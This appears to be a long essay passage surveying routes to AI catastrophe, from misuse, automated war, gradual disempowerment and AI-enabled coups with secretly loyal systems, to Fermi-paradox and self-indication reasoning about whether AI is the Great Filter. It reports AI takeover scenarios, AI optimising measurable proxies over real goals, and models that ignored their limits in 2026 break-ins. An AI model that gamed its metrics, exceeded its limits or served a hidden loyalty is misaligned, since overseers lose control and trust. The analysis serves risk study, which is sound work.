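Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of malicious use is a disease. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. It wanted to bring about the end of the world but lacked the skill. The researchers cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they fear that AI assistants could raise this number by orders of magnitude. Suppose that one in a million people with the ability would try to cause a pandemic. We should then expect 0.03 attackers among 30,000 people, which means probably none, but three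 among three million.

Even a severe pandemic might not do enough permanent damage to count as an AI catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.9 per cent of humanity would leave eight million people, roughly as many as lived on Earth before farming. To cause extinction, it would also have to reach remote islands, polar stations and people who had sealed themselves in, so extinction is much harder to cause than mass death. But an attacker could release several diseases, and survivors might die later as farms and hospitals failed.

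A cyberattack can also do serious damage without coming close to causing extinction. In 2015 Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, but only for a few hours. AI could make such attacks larger, more frequent and harder to trace. A country that blamed the wrong attacker might start a war, which could kill far more people than the attack itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the best defences against misuse lie outside the AI. A model often can't detect that an e-mail it helps to write is part of a fraud, but a filter at the receiving end may catch it. The physicist Nielsen (2026) also puts his hopes in outside defences in *Which Future?*, but is much more worried that they will come too late.

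Nielsen, who first made his argument at length in 2025, thinks superintelligent AI could lead to catastrophe even if it always obeyed people, because it would speed up science enormously. A deep understanding of nature can be used for good or ill, and nobody knows what it will reveal. In 1954, American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that yielded 15 megatons instead of the six they expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would not react. Faster science might also lead unexpectedly to what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. Once many people knew the recipe, one of them might use it.

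Developers could train their AI to refuse dangerous requests, but armies and drug companies have reasons to want models without such limits, and anyone with a copy of a model can often remove them cheaply. Nielsen compares this training to making matches that can't start a harmful fire. Societies control fire mainly with building materials, alarms and fire codes, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than 300 billion dollars a year on fire safety. He sees a rogue AI as a special case of the same problem, a technology with more destructive power than anyone could contain.

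Nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists, and Nielsen accepts that people's intuitions about it differ widely. AI would also speed up the search for defences. A very powerful and obedient AI could watch everyone and stop anybody who tried to use a recipe, although Nielsen fears that such surveillance would lead to authoritarian rule.

A recipe for ruin could kill every human and leave machines behind, or it could destroy both. A germ that killed every human wouldn't harm computers, but a discovery that wrecked the planet's whole surface would destroy them too. Any surviving machines could still be destroyed later. Nielsen points out that any successors to humanity would have to worry about their own successors, and they could also discover a recipe for ruin. The nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor thought that every civilisation had to live through a nuclear crisis, and that those that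 survived spread throughout the universe, but if Nielsen is right, a civilisation has to survive many such crises.

### Wars that nobody chose

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about what a machine would have done in his place.

Researchers have described a "flash war", in which faster weapons give commanders less time to decide, and each side lets AI respond to attacks automatically because it expects the other side to do the same. One system then detects an attack that isn't happening and retaliates. The other side's system strikes back, and the war is over before anyone understands what went wrong. Something similar happened in finance in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped about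 a trillion dollars off the American stock market.

Leaders might accept this danger knowingly. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a military that expects a ten per cent chance of losing control of its AI weapons, but a 99 per cent chance of losing a war without them. If it regards defeat as almost as bad as extinction, it will build the weapons. If its rival reasons the same way, both take the risk, although both would be safer if neither did.

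The AI systems in a flash war would have no goals beyond carrying out their orders. The war might leave scattered survivors or none, and some weapons might keep working until they ran out of fuel. As with most pandemics, the damage to civilisation would be permanent only if everybody died or the survivors never rebuilt.

### Damage that adds up

Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how smaller harms could instead gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would otherwise have survived.

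In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People no longer trust official information, so governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

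A simple model shows what this scenario depends on. Let $d$ be the new damage a society suffers each year, and $r$ the share of its existing damage that it repairs each year. The total damage then settles at

$$D = \frac{d}{r}.$$

If AI does five units of damage to a society each year, and the society repairs half of the accumulated damage each year, the total settles at 10 units. If the society repairs only a tenth, the total climbs to 50. A society that collapses at 40 units could therefore survive in the first case but not in the second. Lost trust and weakened institutions are dangerous partly because they slow repairs.

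One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without anything like extinction. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and that the COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to expect a modern collapse to spread everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because people who lost their power grids would still have books, tools and ruins full of refined metal.

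The collapse would probably also stop AI. Kasirzadeh's scenario contains many separate AI systems that depend on the society they are damaging for electricity, chips and repairs, so they would fail with it unless some could already supply their own.

### An economy that no longer needs people

In other gradual scenarios, the machines keep working while people lose influence. Christiano described an early version in 2019, alongside the takeover that begins in a crisis. In his scenario, AI is good at achieving whatever we can measure, which is often only a rough guide to what we want. A police force might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, which is easier than preventing crime. A company might use it to make profits look good on paper. The figures improve, but people slowly lose the ability to understand or change what is happening.

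Critch and Russell tell a more detailed story about a "production web". Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and it works so well that it replaces the managers. Robots and other software replace most of the remaining staff. Products become cheaper, and for a while almost everyone is better off. Companies that insist on employing people can't compete.

Automated companies then begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can complete deals faster without people. One group of these companies produces everything its members need, including materials, buildings, electricity, transport and machines, so it can operate without human workers or customers. Its companies pursue profit, size, market share and status, goals their software learned by imitating business leaders.

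Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. By then people depend on them for food and other necessities, so shutting them down would also be dangerous. If everyone agrees to a shutdown in time, it leads to decades of hardship and perhaps famine. Otherwise people may fight the companies, or die before they can organise a defence.

No company in this story sets out to harm people, and no single developer is to blame. A group of companies could in principle sustain itself without human help and harm people as a side effect, since algae live on sunlight and materials from the sea without our help, and some of them poison swimmers. But the companies would need electricity, and somebody would have to sell them land and allow them to use it. Governments would also have to miss several chances to act, which Critch and Russell explain by pointing out how long oil and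 tobacco companies resisted regulation.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and shop, but more because these institutions have never been able to function without people. Consumers account for around 70 per cent of American spending, and they can spend because most of them earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them.

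If AI did the work, this dependence would disappear. Companies would have little reason to make things for people without wages, and governments that taxed AI profits would have little reason to educate anyone. An army of machines would fire on a crowd if ordered to. Culture would change too. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them usually die out with those people, but AI systems could keep spreading them.

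Using one part of this system to repair another would be hard. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would no longer be poor, but they would depend completely on a government that doesn't depend on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Some invented growth rates show how people could lose their influence while getting richer. Suppose that people direct 99 per cent of the economy today and that their part grows by two per cent a year, while the part that machines direct grows by ten per cent. After $t$ years the human share is

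$$\frac{0.99 \times 1.02^t}{0.99 \times 1.02^t + 0.01 \times 1.10^t}.$$

The share of the economy that people direct falls to half after about 61 years, when people as a whole are more than three times as rich as they are now. After 120 years they are nearly eleven times as rich but direct only about one per cent of the economy. This is relative disempowerment, which becomes absolute if machines bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter path to the same outcome, in which people lose their jobs to AI and then can't pay for what they need to survive.

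None of this requires an AI that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues say it could happen even if every AI followed its instructions. But their argument is weaker if AI does what its owners really want. People would still own the companies, and they could ask their AI to warn them when they were losing control and to help them keep it. The danger is greatest where anyone who acts on the warning would fall behind their competitors.

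Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow and more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI, which would preserve much of the dependence on people. Kulveit and colleagues believe AI work will become too fast and complicated for people to follow, so companies that keep human supervisors will fall behind. The two groups disagree largely about whether human supervision will remain useful enough to pay for itself and, if it doesn't, whether laws will require it everywhere.

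*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues all assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which a serious crisis could interrupt. The objection matters more for gradual disempowerment, which needs AI to keep replacing people for decades, than for an accumulating collapse, which may do its damage before progress stops.

### A few people with obedient machines

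Anyone who wants to seize a country illegally has always needed help. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officers and officials, and that each independently has a one per cent chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody refuses is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004.$$

Real coups succeed more often than this because officers watch one another and join the side that seems to be winning. But the need for helpers is still a serious obstacle, and even dictators can't rule without them.

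Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to them. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the army or government later adopted. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI better than any human expert at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Forethought thinks that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that even established democracies could fall.

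The AI in this scenario is an agent, but it needs no aims beyond those the plotters give it. Better alignment may even make the plot easier if it means that the AI obeys whoever is in charge. The plot is also dangerous for the plotters, because handing all their weapons to AI would leave them few ways to control it.

Ordinary dictatorships eventually end, because dictators die and their successors quarrel. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could keep a dictatorship in place by watching the whole population without millions of informers and by enforcing the same rules after the ruler's death. Most people might then have no say in their future for a very long time, even if they lived comfortably.

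### Which scenarios do researchers expect?

Very few surveys have asked researchers to compare these scenarios. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say which kind it was likely to be: a takeover by one superintelligent AI, either of Christiano's two failures, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, or something else. No scenario was a clear favourite. The researchers disagreed, had little confidence in their own answers, and gave substantial weight to scenarios that weren't on the list.

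This was a small group of people who already worked on such risks, and they answered before most of the scenarios in this section had been written down. A much larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023 asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals how much concern various outcomes deserved. Of these, 86 per cent said that false information, such as fake videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73 per cent both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for rulers using AI to control their populations. These answers don't rank the routes to extinction, because people may be more concerned about a likely harm than about a much worse but less likely one.

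The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts produced in February 2026, groups the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole. The experts judged that AI systems couldn't yet escape human control permanently, but were getting better at relevant skills such as working alone for long periods. The break-ins of summer 2026, which came after that assessment, showed that models could ignore limits, but didn't show that models could keep control once people noticed.

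An earlier version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), separated risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that contribute to several risks at once. One example is a race between companies or countries, which could lead to unsafe AI, automated weapons and the rapid replacement of workers. The routes to catastrophe are therefore not really independent, although the calculation with five routes assumed they were. They are likely to become more dangerous together, and slowing a race could make several of them less dangerous.

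### Who or what would be left?

The table assumes that each scenario has run its course and that the loss is permanent.

| Scenario | AI agent needed? | Human-like traits needed | Survivors | Prospect of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by an AI with an open-ended goal | Yes, misaligned | Probably general intelligence; lasting goals | The AI, perhaps some people | Likely |
| Takeover by AIs with limited or conflicting goals | Yes, misaligned | Probably general intelligence; lasting goals | One or more AIs, perhaps some people | Open |
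| AI-designed weapon or cyberattack | No | None | Nobody, or scattered people who never rebuild | None |
| Automated war | No | None | Nobody, or scattered people who never rebuild | None |
| Accumulating damage and collapse | No | None | Scattered people who never rebuild | None |
| Production web | Yes, many, with nobody in charge | General intelligence across the group; lasting goals such as profit | Automated companies, perhaps some people | Open |
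| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, many, but none has to seek power | General intelligence | A machine economy and people without influence | Open |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Yes, but obedient | Probably general intelligence | A few rulers, their subjects and their machines | Open |
| Dangerous discovery | No | None | Depends on the discovery | None, or open if machines keep working |

The rows marked "none" depend on when the disaster happens. If a germ killed everyone today, the machines would soon stop too. If the same germ escaped after a production web had formed, the companies could keep mining and building without any human customers. The more a civilisation has automated its industry, the more likely a disaster that kills only living things is to leave working machines behind.

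Gradual disempowerment is hard to classify because its machine economy might grow for a long time without spreading to other stars. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. If that grew by ten per cent a year, after about 95 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and after about 320 years the Sun's entire output. An economy that kept growing at this rate would have to move into space, and its solar collectors might become visible as a Dyson sphere.

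Other stars are a much worse investment because of the long delay, which would also deter an impatient AI. If a company wants a return of ten per cent a year, a probe that takes 400 years to arrive must bring in about 36 million billion times what it cost. The company also couldn't easily sell a distant star's energy at home. A profit-seeking economy could therefore fill one solar system and stop. It would be more likely to expand further if some companies valued size for its own sake, as those in Critch and Russell's story partly do, or if owners sent machines to settle elsewhere without expecting anything back.

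In the milder versions, people would still be alive and might want to settle other stars, but they could do so only if the machine economy left them enough resources. The machines running that economy might also launch probes that no human could veto, for reasons no human understood.

Whether a dictatorship that took power using AI expanded into space would depend on what its few rulers wanted. They might want colonies for glory, or to make sure that no disaster could end their rule. They might also forbid colonies for the reason Hanson gives, that distant settlements are hard to control and could become rivals. Rivals would worry them less if they could build AI that stayed loyal for centuries, even far from home, because they could send it to govern each colony, much as Forethought proposes for its guards on probes.

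## How much does the silence tell us about AI risk?

An AI catastrophe might end with machines spreading through the galaxy or with nothing left that works. Whether the silence should make us more or less worried about AI depends on how often each outcome happens and how many civilisations have faced the risk. A small model shows how these quantities combine, using illustrative numbers because nobody knows the real ones.

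### A model of the silence

Let $N$ be the number of other civilisations that have reached advanced AI, close enough and long enough ago for us to see the result. Let $r$ be the chance that AI destroys or displaces its makers, and $e$ the chance that such a catastrophe leads to visible expansion. Let $s$ be the chance that a civilisation that survives AI expands visibly. The average number of expansions we should see is

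$$N\,[\,re + (1-r)s\,].$$

If the civilisations act independently, the chance of silence is about

$$e^{-N[re+(1-r)s]},$$

where the large $e$ is the mathematical constant 2.718. This is nearly the same as the earlier formula $(1-q)^N$, with $q$ now split between catastrophes and survivors.

When $e$ and $s$ are equal, $r$ does not affect the expected number of expansions. AI changes who expands but not how often, so silence is equally likely whether AI ends one civilisation in ten or nine in ten. If $e$ is larger than $s$, each extra catastrophe raises the expected number of expansions, so silence favours a low $r$. If $s$ is larger, each extra catastrophe lowers that number by removing a civilisation that might have expanded, so silence favours a high $r$.

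The table compares $r = 0.1$ with $r = 0.9$ when $N$ is 1,000.

| $e$ | $s$ | Expansions expected if $r = 0.1$ | Expansions expected if $r = 0.9$ | What silence favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 9 | 1 | $r = 0.9$, by 2,980 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 5.5 | 9.5 | $r = 0.1$, by 55 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 9 | $r = 0.1$, by 2,980 to 1 |

In the top row, AI catastrophes never lead to expansion, and one survivor in a hundred expands. If AI ends 90 per cent of civilisations, a hundred survive, one of them expands on average, and the chance of silence is about 37 per cent. If AI ends only 10 per cent, nine expand on average, and the chance of silence is about 0.012 per cent. Silence is therefore roughly 2,980 times as likely in the first case as in the second. Someone who started with even odds between the two values of $r$ should now be more than 99.9 per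 cent sure of the higher one.

In the bottom row, the same silence supports the opposite conclusion just as strongly. To choose between the rows, we need a theory of what AIs and survivors would do, because $e$ is an average over every kind of catastrophe, from an AI with an open-ended goal to an automated war that leaves only ruins. $s$ is also an average, over survivors who settle the galaxy, those who ban colonies and those who die of something else.

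The model also assumes that $r$ is the same for us as for every other civilisation. If alien AI is very different from ours, we can learn little about our own chances from what happened to its makers.

### When nobody else is there

The table takes it for granted that 1,000 other civilisations have built AI. Suppose instead that $N$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000. With no other civilisations, silence is certain whatever $r$ is. The comparison in the top row then becomes

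$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 e^{-1}}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 e^{-9}} \approx 1.4.$$

The odds fall from 2,980 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. Starting from even odds, the silence raises the chance that $r$ is 0.9 from 50 to only 58 per cent, but raises the chance that we are alone from 50 to 84 per cent. The odds in the bottom row of the table fall in the same way, so an optimist who relies on them also ends up with about 1.4 to 1.

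In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that it is quite plausible that $N$ is zero, and that people overlook this because they multiply single best guesses. In their toy example, the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1. Multiplying these guesses gives one in a billion, or an average of 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about $4 \times 10^{-44}$.

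But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time. Multiplying the best guesses misses this possibility because it leaves out the cases where a factor is very small, and one such factor is enough to make the whole product tiny.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord apply the same reasoning to the Drake equation in two ways. They randomly combine published guesses for each factor, and they also assess for themselves how uncertain each factor is.

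| Basis of the estimate | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own assessment | 52% | 38% |
| Their own assessment, after the silence | 53–99.6% | 39–85% |

The range in the last row comes from different views of what we have observed. Failed searches for signals from nearby stars change the estimates by only a few percentage points. The high figures come from the much stronger observation that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy.

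Most of the uncertainty in Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's assessment concerns the origin of life. Nobody knows how often lifeless chemicals assemble into something that can evolve. If life needs one particular long molecule, the waiting time rises exponentially with the molecule's length, so a small uncertainty about the length produces a huge uncertainty about the time. The three researchers let the rate vary over about 200 powers of ten, with a middle value of one origin of life per habitable planet, an assumption that favours alien life. Their estimate of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy has a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32, because a few scenarios with very many civilisations dominate the mean.

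The Drake equation leaves out civilisations that have died, so these percentages aren't the chance that $N$ is zero. Correcting for this multiplies the equation's count by at most about $10^{10}$, on the ranges that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use. They give a 38 per cent chance that the count is below $10^{-10}$, in which case it would be below one even after the largest correction. Before we take the silence into account, the chance that our galaxy has never had another civilisation is therefore between about 38 and 52 per cent. Equal weights for 0 and 1,000 are not far from that, at least for one galaxy.

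In the same paper, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord ask which factor best explains the silence. Depending on which observations they include, the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and $10^{37}$, whereas the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by a factor of about two at most. Nearly all of the change is in the factor that was most uncertain beforehand. They conclude that the silence gives very little reason to expect our own extinction.

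They note two ways this could fail. Biologists might narrow the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven powers of ten, or the chance that a civilisation becomes detectable might be radically uncertain. The second matters for AI. Their assessment gives every civilisation at least a one in a hundred chance of becoming detectable, which excludes from the start a filter that stops all but one in a billion at that stage. Anyone who takes such a filter seriously would learn more about it from the silence than these researchers do.

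### Does our own existence count as evidence?

So far the calculation has treated our existence as uninformative, since every observer exists. Some philosophers disagree. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. For example, suppose a coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. If you wake up in one of the rooms and can't see the number, then under SIA tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, the odds return to even, because both outcomes put ten people in those rooms.

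Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, applied this rule to the Great Filter. Her diagram, which Hanson explains in *Very Bad News*, shows three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter comes before life in one world and before intelligence in another, and only one planet in each reaches our stage. In the last world, the filter comes just before space colonisation, so all three planets reach our stage. Three of the five planets with observers like us are therefore in the world with the late filter. If the worlds are equally likely at first, SIA raises the chance of a late filter from one third to three fifths. With a thousand planets per world, it would rise to 99.8 per cent.

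The effect can outweigh strong prior doubts. Suppose the whole filter covers twenty powers of ten. If half of it is ahead of us, one in $10^{10}$ potential civilisations reaches our stage. If at most one power of ten is ahead, only one in $10^{19}$ or $10^{20}$ does. The first case has at least a billion times as many civilisations at our stage, so even someone who gave it odds of one in a billion should now think it at least as likely as not. Hanson drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity after reading Grace's argument, and became more eager to build refuges.

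In the AI model, the case with no other civilisations contains one civilisation at our stage, and the case with 1,000 others contains 1,001. Weighting the cases by these numbers gives

$$\frac{1 + 1001\,e^{-1}}{1 + 1001\,e^{-9}} \approx 330.$$

SIA therefore restores much of the evidence that the possibility of being alone had removed, because it makes that possibility very unlikely. Given the silence, the chance that we are alone is 84 per cent without SIA and about 0.5 per cent with it.

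SIA doesn't always make AI look more dangerous. If AIs that kill their makers expand and survivors don't, as in the bottom row of the table, the same weighting favours $r = 0.1$ by about 330 to 1. A commenter on *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, where Grace summarises her later work, infers that under SIA we should worry less about AI relative to other dangers. That inference depends on a high value of $e$, because an AI catastrophe that leaves a dead planet is a late filter, which SIA makes more likely.

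SIA also makes the silence informative if expansions always arrive before observers can evolve, because worlds with fewer expansions have more room for observers like us. Someone who ignores their own existence as evidence should learn nothing from the silence in that case, since observers would find it in every world that had them. Without SIA, the figure of 2,980 to 1 applies only to expansions that we could have lived to see.

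### Reasons to doubt SIA

Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, compared SIA with two rival rules and accepted that at most one of the three could be right. One rival, the self-sampling assumption, favours worlds where people like you are a large fraction of all observers of some chosen type. If that type includes our descendants, the rule favours a late filter, which would make us a larger fraction by preventing most of them from existing. This is essentially the doomsday argument. If a different type is chosen, the rule can favour a small filter in the past or imply little about the future. Grace found that SIA and the third rule, which resembles it, reliably imply a higher risk of extinction, while self-sampling does so only under some assumptions.

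Many people reject SIA because of Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between two equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who follows SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. The philosopher's confidence seems absurd, and Grace's argument for a late filter relies on the same reasoning.

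Other critics accept SIA but question what follows from it. *SIA won't doom you*, a forum post written in reply to Grace, points out that SIA favours any world with many civilisations at our stage, including some with no filter. For example, life might have started late everywhere, so that the galaxy is full of civilisations like ours that haven't had time to spread. A reader answers that civilisations would then have to become common at almost exactly our moment in the history of the universe. That would be a remarkable coincidence, but SIA gives this world the same boost as one with a late filter and just as many civilisations at our stage, so the choice between them depends on which was more plausible beforehand.

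The post also shows that SIA can favour a world simply because it is large. If worlds with early filters contain enough extra planets, they can have as many civilisations at our stage as worlds with late filters, and SIA won't favour either. Grace replies that SIA still favours a late filter among worlds of the same size. That seems the fairer comparison, since there is no obvious reason for a universe with an early filter to be bigger. According to the post, SIA will probably raise the chance of doom, but only slightly.

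An infinite universe contains infinitely many civilisations at our stage whether they arise around every star or once in a billion galaxies, so simply counting them no longer favours either possibility. Counting civilisations per unit volume of space restores Grace's result, but that is an extra choice that doesn't follow from SIA.

*Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised another objection, which its author later withdrew. It argued that we know we live on Earth in particular, so civilisations elsewhere can't affect how many copies of us there are. The objection fails because, even given that we are on Earth, life here is more likely under a late filter than an early one. Suppose there are four planets, and an early filter allows life on one of them while a late filter allows it on all four. Earth then has a one in four chance of having life under an early filter and is certain to have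 it under a late one.

Carl Shulman grants SIA entirely in his reply, which Xu sets out from interviews with him in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*. Grace assumes that people who seem to be at our stage live on young planets. But a civilisation that had filled many galaxies could run computer simulations of earlier times, and the people in them would have the same evidence as we do. If each of its galaxies held a trillion times as many of these simulated people as a galaxy of doomed civilisations would hold real ones, SIA would favour expansion by a trillion to one. Even if the chance that such simulations are possible were only one in a million, the odds would still be a million to one in favour of expansion.

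Xu concludes that SIA implies we are probably in a simulation, but doesn't strongly support any view about late filters in the world outside it. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which recalculates Hanson and colleagues' model under several rules, similarly finds that SIA doesn't imply doom once the model includes simulated people.

This works as an objection to anyone who uses SIA to predict a late filter and then ignores simulations, but it is less reassuring about our future. If we assume that we are not in a simulation, the simulated people no longer count, and Grace's argument applies again. If we are in one, our future depends on whoever runs it, and they may not want to use the computing power needed to simulate a whole galaxy. Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA. They prefer to work out which decisions to make instead of assigning a probability to being one observer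 or another.

### How much the starting assumptions matter

Published analyses of the silence use more careful mathematics than the model with two values of $N$, but they have the same problem. In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, Verendel and Häggström (2015) consider three probabilities: that a planet develops simple life, that simple life leads to a civilisation like ours, and that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. The third is the $q$ that matters for our future. They don't count our own existence as evidence, though they note that philosophers haven't settled whether it should count.

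They first assume that each chance is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With $10^{22}$ suitable planets, the silence then lowers the expected value of $q$ from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent. But this assumption gives almost no weight to very small chances. It puts the probability that life arises on fewer than one planet in $10^{50}$ at only $10^{-50}$, although a chance that small is easy to imagine if life depends on one long molecule.

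They also try giving equal weight to every power of ten down to $10^{-100}$. The product of three such chances exceeds $10^{-22}$ only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so silence was already likely under nearly every combination. The expected value of $q$ starts at about 0.4 per cent, and the silence lowers it by only about a fiftieth. The two calculations use the same observations and the same number of planets, and differ only in what they assume about very small chances.

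Verendel and Häggström mainly asked whether finding alien life would be bad news. Either of these starting points supports Hanson and Bostrom's argument that it would be. But universes may differ in how easily every kind of complexity arises in them. If the three chances are always equal, finding simple life suggests that complexity arises easily in our universe, and the expected value of $q$ rises. Verendel and Häggström consider perfect equality too extreme, but show that a slightly looser version gives the same result.

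Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*, advise trusting cheap and promising safety measures less, because earlier civilisations have probably tried them and failed, and considering measures that others might have overlooked. This advice also applies to Garrett's remedies. In the model with $e = 0$, its strength depends on how sure we are that other civilisations have tried the measure. If a measure saves either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of civilisations from AI, and 1,000 civilisations have certainly used it, the silence favours the 10 per cent figure by 2,980 to 1. If there may never have been any other civilisations, the odds are only 1.4 to 1, which gives little reason to abandon a promising measure.

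Miller's later paper, *When two existential risks are better than one*, argues that strong evidence for both a late filter and a hostile AI might be better news than strong evidence for only one. He treats them as dangers that can't both destroy us, since a hostile AI would go on to expand. Two warnings could be reassuring if they showed that our methods for spotting danger were unreliable. Suppose those methods either are perfect or raise an alarm about everything. If they warned us only about AI, we would know that they work and that we are in trouble. If they warned us about both dangers, we would know that they are worthless, and our estimate of the risk would be the same as before the warnings. But if a hostile AI might stay at home or break down, it could itself be the late filter, and the two warnings would support each other.

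The analysis closest to Grace's comes from Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*. Ord also co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which found little reason for pessimism, but the later paper adopts SIA. Let $\gamma$ be the rate at which civilisations like ours appear, $q$ the chance that one goes on to expand between galaxies, and $v$ its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The number of observers who find themselves in unoccupied space is proportional to

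$$\gamma\,e^{-\gamma q v^3 S},$$

where $S$ is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. A higher $\gamma$ produces more civilisations but also more expansions, which leave less empty space for newcomers. Olson and Ord give every power of ten for $\gamma$ equal weight over a very wide range. Averaging over that range leaves each combination of $q$ and $v$ with a weight proportional to

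$$\frac{1}{q\,v^3}.$$

SIA therefore favours a small chance of expansion and, even more strongly, slow spacecraft. Someone who thought top speeds of 10 and 90 per cent of the speed of light were equally likely should become 99.9 per cent sure of the lower one. A perfect search of the sky that found nothing would cancel the shift in $v$, because fast civilisations are the ones we wouldn't see before they arrived. It would not affect the shift in $q$. Only our own successful expansion would cancel that shift, and that would come too late to be a useful warning.

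If $q$ is the product of several independent chances of getting past different dangers, the same shift applies to each chance. Olson and Ord conclude that SIA raises the estimate of every independent risk that all civilisations must face. For AI, this holds only if a catastrophe makes expansion less likely. In the AI model, $q$ equals $re + (1-r)s$. When $e$ is zero, raising $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 makes $q$ nine times smaller, so SIA favours the higher risk by 9 to 1. When $e$ and $s$ are equal, the odds stay even. When only catastrophes lead to expansion, SIA favours the lower risk by 9 to 1.

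The next table gives the odds in favour of $r = 0.9$ over $r = 0.1$, with $e = 0$ and $s = 0.01$ in every row. In the last row, the average number of civilisations in view can be far below one, as in Olson and Ord's model.

| Assumption about other civilisations | Odds without SIA | Odds with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1,000 | 2,980 to 1 | 2,980 to 1 |
| 0 or 1,000, equally likely | 1.4 to 1 | 330 to 1 |
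| An average between $10^{-100}$ and $10^{10}$, with every power of ten equally likely | 1.01 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

The last row probably best reflects how little we know about how often civilisations arise. On that row's assumptions, the silence is almost no evidence about AI unless we accept SIA, and only moderately strong evidence if we do.

Olson and Ord suggest a way to test the whole approach. If SIA is right, engineers should find very fast spacecraft surprisingly hard to build, and projects like Breakthrough Starshot, which aimed at 20 per cent of the speed of light, should meet frustrating obstacles. If much higher speeds turn out to be practical, that would discredit both the prediction about speed and the pessimism about survival. However, the test can't distinguish AI from any other danger, and a project might fail only because it had too little money.

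### What is left of the three conclusions

Writers have concluded from the silence that AI is the Great Filter, that it can't be, and that it probably won't destroy us. Once the model allows for AI catastrophes that aren't followed by expansion into space, some of these claims are much better supported than others.

AI could be the filter, but only if it stops expansion almost every time. Suppose a million civilisations have built AI and one survivor in a hundred expands. To bring the average number of expansions down to about two, AI would have to end all but one civilisation in 10,000, and no more than about one of these catastrophes in a million could itself lead to expansion. Even then, the chance of silence would be only about 14 per cent. If civilisations almost never arise, we would expect the same silence without any of these conditions. AI therefore remains a possible filter, but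 the silence alone gives little reason to believe that it is the filter.

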